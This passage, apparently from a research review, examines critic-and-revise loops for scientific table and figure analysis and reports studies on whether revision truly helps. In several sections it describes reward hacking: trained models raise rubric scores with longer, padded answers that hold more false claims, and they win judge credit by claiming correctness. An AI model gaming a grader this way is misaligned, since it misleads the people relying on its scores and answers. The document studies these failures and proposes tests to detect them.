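Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report much better results from revision in *CriticGen*. They trained one model to write a rubric for each answer, with an average of 8.4 criteria, and a second model to apply one criterion at a time. For each criterion, the second model gives a score from 0 to 5, a reason, a suggestion and a rewritten answer. The version built on Qwen2.5-7B improved the answer in 73.17 percent of cases, left its rating unchanged in 20.11 percent and made it worse in 6.72 percent.

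GPT-5 judged which answers had improved, and it had also written the rubrics, reasons, suggestions and revised answers that CriticGen learned from. The results therefore show that CriticGen revises in ways that GPT-5 rates as improvements. Two other models had to agree with GPT-5's scores before an example entered the dataset, which guards against scores peculiar to GPT-5 but not against biases that all three models share. Du and colleagues had people rate the rubrics, but report no human ratings of the revised answers.

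The comparison also favors the revised version, because GPT-5 judged the two versions only on the criterion that had guided the revision. If the writer made an explanation clearer but introduced a wrong number, the revision would still count as an improvement when the criterion was clarity. Many of the questions came from mathematics collections with known answers, so Du and colleagues could have counted how many right answers became wrong after revision, as Wan and colleagues did.

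The comparison between models is more reliable, because the same judge graded all of them. Without training, Qwen2.5-7B improved 69.49 percent of answers and damaged 10.76 percent. Training raised the improvement rate by less than 4 points but cut the damage rate by more than a third. Mistral-7B damaged 27.42 percent of answers, while the larger Qwen2.5-32B damaged 4.32 percent without special training. The choice of model affected the number of harmful revisions more than the number of helpful ones.

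### Comments that name the change

Du and colleagues also tested which parts of the feedback matter. They trained versions of a four-billion-parameter model with some parts removed:

| What the model writes before the new answer | Answers improved |
|---|---|
| Score, reason and suggestion | 73.54% |
| Score and suggestion | 60.48% |
| Score and reason | 61.57% |
| Nothing | 62.35% |

The critic's feedback can include a reason the answer lost points and a suggested edit, such as inserting a step before the conclusion to rule out negative values. Giving the writer both added 11 points, while giving either one alone added nothing. Rewriting without a written diagnosis still improved 62 percent of answers, so most of the benefit came from having a second try.

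Bilal and colleagues also found that most of the gain came from rewriting rather than from the critique. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4 percent on the 500 mathematics problems with the plain vote, 55.6 percent with rewriting but no critique, and 58.0 percent with both. Crediting a critic with the whole difference between a first and a second draft is therefore likely to overstate its contribution.

For the laser paragraph, a comment such as "completeness: 0, discuss the physical significance in more depth" prompts the writer to add text without specifying what to add. Qwen3-VL-8B would probably respond with more praise for the beam. A useful comment would be: "The bunch is about 2.1 millimeters long and the wavelength is 0.1 millimeters. Compare them, and say what this implies about how the emission starts." This comment includes the evidence and a specific edit, and a person can check afterwards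 whether the writer made that edit.

The comment should also specify what to leave unchanged. If the accuracy grade is 2, the critic can add one sentence telling the writer to keep all seven values exactly as they are. This addresses the second half of the net-change formula, which ordinary feedback leaves out.

### Evidence from outside the draft

A critic that has the same information as the writer can only reconsider it. Guo and colleagues explain their flat self-critique result by saying that a model critiquing itself can't introduce information it lacks. The insensitive score weakens that result, but other findings point in the same direction. Giving models the captions, sections and citations connected to a table or figure raised their text-similarity scores by at least a relative 4.42 percent, whether a model worked alone or in the Anagent team.

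*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues (2024) showing that models can fail to improve when they correct their own reasoning without external feedback. It also describes CRITIC (Gou and colleagues, 2024), a system that bases its comments on the results of outside tools.

Letting Anagent's critic run Python, as the expert already can, would be a small change. A comment based on a calculation is much less likely to be a false alarm, and false alarms do the most harm to good drafts.

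Restating the task can help even without new facts. In Wan and colleagues' own method, the model writes down the problem's variables and constraints, then answers again with that description in view. Average accuracy on the five problem sets rose from 30 to 54 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 69 to 72 percent for DeepSeek-R1, whereas Self-Refine had lowered accuracy for both models. A writer analyzing a scientific table could similarly work from the saved list of key findings instead of criticisms of the draft.

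### When the comments are right and the writer fails

Even a perfect critic helps little if the writer can't act on its comments. Jiang and colleagues tested whether models can act on accurate comments by replacing the critic with a program that is never wrong. Nineteen models wrote texts under strict rules, such as meeting an exact word count while keeping certain phrases, or placing given words at given positions. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them.

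Success rates, averaged over three types of rule, ranged from 17.4 percent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0 percent. The strongest models almost always use exact feedback successfully on tasks like these, but the small models that researchers often use to save money often fail. Qwen3 4B and 8B, from the same family as Anagent's writers, succeeded 32.4 and 38.1 percent of the time.

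Model size explains only part of this, since Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8 percent and the larger Qwen3 32B only 56.0. The models also differed when Jiang and colleagues gave them the same drafts to revise, so the quality of the first draft doesn't explain the gap. Starting from drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B met the word-count rules 84.6 percent of the time, while Qwen3 14B itself met them 15.8 percent of the time. One larger Qwen3 model typically left the word count unchanged when the program prompted it to add up to 20 words.

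Word counts are an unusual weakness of language models, and scientific comments require other kinds of changes, though some of Anagent's tasks do set a length. Models can also fail to act on feedback about factual answers. Jiang and colleagues cite another group's paper, *Feedback Friction* (2025), which found that this can happen even when the critique was written with access to the right answers.

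In the net-change formula, this is a low chance of fixing a flagged error. If that chance drops from 50 to 10 percent in the illustrative example, the half-right draft loses 1.5 points instead of gaining 8.5. Making the writer follow more of the critic's comments doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because it would also act on more false alarms. The writer needs to be able to check comments against the source and reject those that are wrong.

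Researchers can find out whether the critic or the writer is failing by having an expert write the comments for a few dozen drafts. If the revisions are still poor, the writer is limiting their quality, and a better critic won't help much.

### How many rounds

If the flag, fix and break rates stay constant, repeated revision moves a draft's accuracy toward a fixed level. In the illustrative example, that level is 76 percent. A draft that starts 50 percent right reaches 58.5 percent after one round, 64.2 after two and 68.0 after three, but never passes 76. A draft that starts at 80 percent falls toward the same level. Raising that level requires a better critic or writer.

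In real revision loops, scores don't always rise with more rounds. Bilal and colleagues tested two to five rounds on 40 competition problems. With eight solutions per problem, Ministral-8B scored 45.0 percent with two rounds, 35.0 with three, 42.5 with four and 40.0 with five. Each problem is worth 2.5 percentage points, so most of this variation could be chance, but the results give no evidence that more rounds help.

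Writers can also get stuck repeating earlier drafts. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, between 79 and 90 percent of the failed runs, depending on the type of rule, included a draft that matched an earlier one character for character. On the word-count task, runs that had repeated a draft by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later. For two of the models, deleting the earlier conversation raised the share of runs that escaped the repetition on the next draft by 42 and 49 percentage points, but it raised final success by only 11 and 5 points. Some models kept improving into the later rounds on word counts, where the program could report exactly how far off they were.

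For scientific analysis, one revision is a sensible default. A second is worth trying if the critic still identifies a specific error and cites evidence for it. The loop should stop when the critic finds no such error or the writer repeats an earlier draft.

### Keeping the old draft

The last safeguard is to keep the first draft unless a check shows that the second is better. In the Game of 24, a program can do this check perfectly. It would have kept all 83 of DeepSeek-R1's right answers and added the five that the model fixed, for a total of 88 instead of 51.

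Suppose the check is imperfect and identifies the better draft 80 percent of the time. It would accept four of DeepSeek-R1's five repairs and about seven of its 37 breakages, leaving about 80 right answers. That is far more than the 51 left without a check, but still fewer than with no revision at all. At CriticGen's reported rates, the same check would block about 5 of the 7 harmful revisions in every 100, but also 15 of the 73 helpful ones. The check helps most when first drafts are already good, and it can make results worse overall when they are poor, unless a harmful revision is much worse than a missed improvement.

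Comparing whole drafts also means that when a revision repairs one sentence and breaks another, the grader has to keep both changes or neither. The writer could instead return only the revised passages, each with the comment it answers, while a program copies the rest of the draft word for word. A grader that didn't write the comments could then accept or reject each change separately. In the laser paragraph, it would accept the new sentence about the length of the bunch and reject the one about shot noise, and all seven values would stay the same.

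## When a higher score does not mean a better analysis

A grader can pick the better of two drafts only if it can distinguish real improvement from apparent improvement. Anagent's design makes this difficult because the critic gives the writer feedback on the same five dimensions that the judge then scores, so the writer may raise its score without improving the science. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on repairing faulty rubrics, calls the general problem reward hacking and uses the definition from a 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues, in which raising an imperfect measure of quality lowers the quality itself. A score that rises while quality stays the same would also mislead readers of a results table.

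### The argument against a shared rubric

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias here means anything else that the judge rewards, such as length, flattery or a text's claims about its own correctness. The argument then has four steps:

1. The critic points out where the draft falls short of the rubric, and the writer changes those passages.
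2. Some changes improve the analysis. Others only make it look better to a grader with that rubric. A writer could answer a comment about completeness by mentioning the length of the laser's electron bunch, for example, without comparing it to the wavelength.
3. The judge has the same rubric, so it may reward both kinds of change.
4. The rise in the judge's score therefore doesn't reveal how much the analysis improved.

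Noise in the scores mostly averages out, and a constant bias cancels when researchers compare two drafts. But a bias that grows during revision distorts the comparison. If a critic scores longer text higher, for example, a longer second draft can gain points even when its analysis is no better.

How much harm sharing the rubric does depends on how common the cosmetic changes are, which only an experiment can determine. The argument is right about a given system if the judge's score rises between drafts while experts see no improvement. If experts see about as much improvement as the scores indicate, sharing the rubric did little damage.

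### What Anagent's critic learned

Guo and colleagues gave the critic the judge's five criteria and trained it on 12,826 examples. For each draft, they collected comments from a small Qwen model and from Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. They kept Gemini's comments only if applying them raised both the word-based and meaning-based text-similarity scores of the draft. They then trained the critic to pick Gemini's comments out of a set of options.

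So the critic learned which comments bring a draft closer to the authors' prose. This often improves the draft, but not always. For the laser table, telling the writer to mention the focusing magnets, as the authors do, would probably raise the similarity score more than telling it to compare the bunch with the wavelength, although that comparison leads to the paper's main point. Also, the preferred option always came from Gemini, so the critic could have done well in training by recognizing Gemini's style.

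The loop is less circular than it could have been because the training target was not the judge's score. But the judge compares each analysis with the same authors' prose, so a draft closer to that prose should tend to do better on both measures. Training also pushed the writer toward that prose. The writer first learned to reproduce the authors' analyses, and reinforcement learning later rewarded it for similarity to them and for staying between half and one and a half times their length.

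The judge's scores show what changed. These are the average gains from supervised fine-tuning across the six open models, compared with the same teams before training:

| Dimension | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Completeness | 17.8 |
| Faithfulness | 7.7 |
| Format | 7.3 |
| Clarity | 3.6 |
| Accuracy | 2.8 |

Completeness and faithfulness, which the judge measures most directly against the reference analysis, rose most. Accuracy, which concerns the table itself, rose least. Scores would rise this way if the systems had mainly learned to cover what authors usually cover. But completeness also started lowest, at about 33 percent, so it had the most room for real improvement.

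The expert study is the best counterevidence. Experts scored Anagent 10.15 points above the single model, compared with the judge's gap of 8.89, and the experts' gap was larger on all five dimensions. If the judge's gap had been mostly bias, the experts' gap should have been smaller. Guo and colleagues also reran the 120 tables and figures from their early trials with the same base model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Hallucination errors fell by about 33 percent and errors in reading tables and figures by about 12 percent.

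This makes it likely that Anagent's advantage is real, but both comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't show that the critic contributed to it. The human experts also graded with the same five criteria, so they had no obvious place to record it if revision made the analyses longer and duller.

### Training on rubric scores

More evidence comes from research that uses rubric scores to train a model. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores each one against a rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Hundreds of rounds of this optimize for the rubric score far more strongly than Anagent's single revision does, so any resulting harm should be larger and easier to see.

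*RubricArmor* cites an early demonstration by Gao and colleagues (2023), who trained language models against a learned scoring model instead of a written rubric. Past a certain point, further training lowered the score from a better, "gold" scoring model.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. A weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, scored one version during training, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, scored another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the answers against the same criteria.

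With the weak grader, the training score kept rising almost to the end of training. The panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 on a scale of 0 to 1, then slipped to 0.36. The model had improved, but a growing share of its gains in training score was false. Early in training, all three panel members rejected 39 percent of the criteria that the weak grader had newly marked as met. By the end, they rejected 65 percent. With the stronger grader, that share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

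The grader gave false credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, answers that implied a point without stating it, and answers that were on the right topic but didn't make the right claim. These three errors were about equally common. A scientific analysis could get undeserved completeness points through any of them.

### When the grader is right and the rubric is incomplete

A better grader did not solve the whole problem. Using the medical model trained with the stronger grader, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare its answers with those of the untrained model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4 percent. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

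| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

"Rubric-free", Mahmoud and colleagues' term for the second comparison, isn't quite accurate. The judges didn't have each question's list of criteria, but their prompt defined these five qualities, with anchors, and told them to pay special attention to false claims. The experiment therefore compares two rubrics, and a reader who wanted maximum coverage might prefer the first.

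The increase in incorrect claims is harder to dismiss. The answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Within each question, answers that met more of the criteria calling for content tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher share of them (−0.01). The model probably didn't become more careless, but it made more claims at roughly the same error rate, so the reader still gets more errors.

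The likely reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9 percent to things it should avoid, such as false statements. Anagent's rubric is better protected because accuracy and faithfulness make up two-fifths of its score. Results on HealthBench suggest that this kind of balance helps. About 22 percent of HealthBench's weight is on things to avoid, and the overall rating dropped by 0.24 instead of 1.02.

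*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes higher scores without better answers to the way points are added up. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a weighted sum of separate criteria, then used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score the answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Scores rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria specific to each question, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which test whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient.

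The trained model answered the patient message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters. It failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor must not be buried in verbose text. Cutting the answers by 42 percent did not change the physicians' score, so length was not the whole explanation.

Under a weighted sum, a model that misses the one decision that matters can make up the points with easy extras. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave points for a group only if all its criteria were met, the model recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its points, such as a delay in urgent care. This raised the physicians' score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's.

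Anagent's equal-weight average also lets gains in some grades offset losses in others. A revision loop could apply the grouping idea by accepting a new draft only if neither accuracy nor faithfulness has fallen, however much the other three grades have risen.

The same paper has an easy way to find such weaknesses before any training. The researchers edited 300 of the untrained model's medical answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. The equivalent test for the laser text would be to add a phrase such as "space-charge effects" without explaining it and, separately, to delete the sentence about the 3 THz resonance. If the first edit raises the completeness grade and the second doesn't lower it, the grade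 encourages the writer to add jargon and gives it no reason to keep the finding.

Rubric scores also can't rank answers that all earn full marks. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers to a question earned full marks in 41.2 percent of cases at one stage of training. The paper found that the judge could also give high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. The scores dropped when the researchers told the judge to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for each content criterion.

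### Cases where rubric rewards helped

Training on rubric scores can also improve results on tests whose scores don't depend on a grader's judgment. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports one of the clearest cases. After training on science questions with the ordinary weighted sum, accuracy on GPQA, a very hard multiple-choice science test, rose from 41.1 to 44.7 percent for the smaller model and from 42.9 to 49.8 percent for the larger. On the 198-question version used, those gains are about 7 and 14 more right answers. However, accuracy on medical exam questions fell slightly after the medical training, from 65.2 to 62.6 percent for the smaller model.

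In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the medical model trained with the stronger grader improved on HealthBench from 0.214 to 0.316 and kept nearly all of that gain to the end of training. With the weak grader, the score peaked at 0.293 and fell to 0.277. HealthBench also uses a model to grade answers against a rubric, but physicians wrote that rubric and the medical model had not trained on it.

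CollabSciReM, the system from Gaddipati and colleagues with similar grading dimensions, is the closest example to Anagent. They had GPT-5-mini score 8,620 artificial research conversations and trained small models to favor the higher-scoring ones. They then used a judge from a different model family, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so that the evaluation wouldn't simply repeat GPT-5-mini's preferences. In a blind study, experts in the relevant fields reported fewer hallucinated responses from CollabSciReM than from the original model or a version trained with a general-purpose reward. They also rated CollabSciReM significantly higher on novelty than the version trained with the general-purpose reward.

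On GPQA, the Llama model's score rose from 22.6 to 31.7 percent and the Qwen model's from 29.5 to 33.5, but both models fell by about two points or slightly more on TheoremQA, a set of problems that require applying theorems. Guessing would score 25 percent on GPQA, so the original Llama model was probably losing points for unfinished or badly formatted answers, and part of its gain may come from fixing those problems.

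Gaddipati and colleagues included a length penalty in the reward, which the medical experiments did not, and their models improved on GPQA while writing much shorter answers. The penalty makes it harder for a model to raise its score by listing everything it knows. Anagent's rubric has no such penalty.

### A before-and-after test

None of these experiments followed drafts through a critic's revisions and had people rate them before and after. Doing this for Anagent would not be very expensive. Researchers could freeze the first drafts for 200 tasks and have the writer revise each one twice, once with the critic's comments and once, as a control, with only an instruction to improve it. Several measurements together would then separate real improvement from a rising score:

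| Measurement | If the analyses improved | If only the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| Anagent's own judge | Higher | Higher |
| Outside judge with a different rubric | Higher | Flat or lower |
| Experts comparing drafts blind | Prefer the revision | No preference, or prefer the first draft |
| Planted errors | Mostly gone | Mostly still there |
| Unsupported claims | No more than before | More than before |

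An outside judge should come from a fourth model family, such as Anthropic's Claude, because Anagent already involves three: its writer and critic can both be Qwen models, the critic learned from Gemini's comments, and Anagent's own judge comes from OpenAI. The outside judge should be given the table or figure, and its rubric should cover qualities that Anagent's rubric omits, such as whether the analysis is concise and states the main finding early.

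The choice of judge matters because a judge similar to the one used in training can understate the damage. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the training grader's family found a smaller loss on the physicians' criteria than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did.

Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades every test answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, a constant bias in either judge can't be the cause, but a bias that depends on the text could be. For example, if the stronger judge marks down long answers, its scores will fall as the answers grow, even if the added material is good.

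One outside judge is also not enough. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared a model's answers before and after training on science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 1.2 percent of comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 90.3 percent. Either result alone would have looked conclusive, but they contradict each other, so at least one judge was wrong.

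In a simpler variation that needs no second rubric, researchers could remove one dimension, such as faithfulness, from the critic's prompt but leave it in the judge's. If the faithfulness grade still rises, the revision probably improved the analysis beyond what the critic checked. If only the other four grades rise, the writer is revising only for the dimensions in the critic's prompt.

Experts should see the two drafts in random order, without knowing which is the revision, and say which they prefer before they see any rubric. If they prefer the revision in 60 percent of 200 pairs, the 95 percent margin of error is about 7 percentage points, small enough to rule out an even split. With 100 pairs, the margin would be nearly 10 points, which is barely small enough. Experts should also be able to answer that neither draft is better, because many revisions will change very little.

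The researchers would plant one known error in each draft of a second set, such as a peak current of 1,120 amperes instead of 112. For each error, they would record whether the critic flagged it, whether the writer fixed it, and whether it spread, for instance if the writer went on to praise the unusually high current. The most informative cases would be those where the judge's total score rises while the error remains. The researchers would also use an equal number of drafts without planted errors to measure how often the writer introduces a new error while revising.

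To find unsupported claims, someone has to divide each draft into separate claims and check each one against the table, the paper and any sources the expert agent retrieved. A language model can divide the drafts, but a person should check at least a sample of the verdicts. The authors' paragraph must not be the standard, because a correct observation that is missing from it would then count as unsupported.

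The results should include both the number and the share of unsupported claims. If a first draft has one unsupported claim out of ten and the revision has two out of twenty, the share is 10 percent in both. A faithfulness grade based on proportions wouldn't change, and the completeness grade may well rise, but a scientist using the revision would have two unsupported claims to find instead of one.

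Having two judges grade three versions of 200 analyses would cost $540, at the 45 cents per analysis that Guo and colleagues paid. Most of the money would go to the experts, so it makes sense to run the judges first and give the experts the pairs on which the judges disagree, plus a random sample of the rest.
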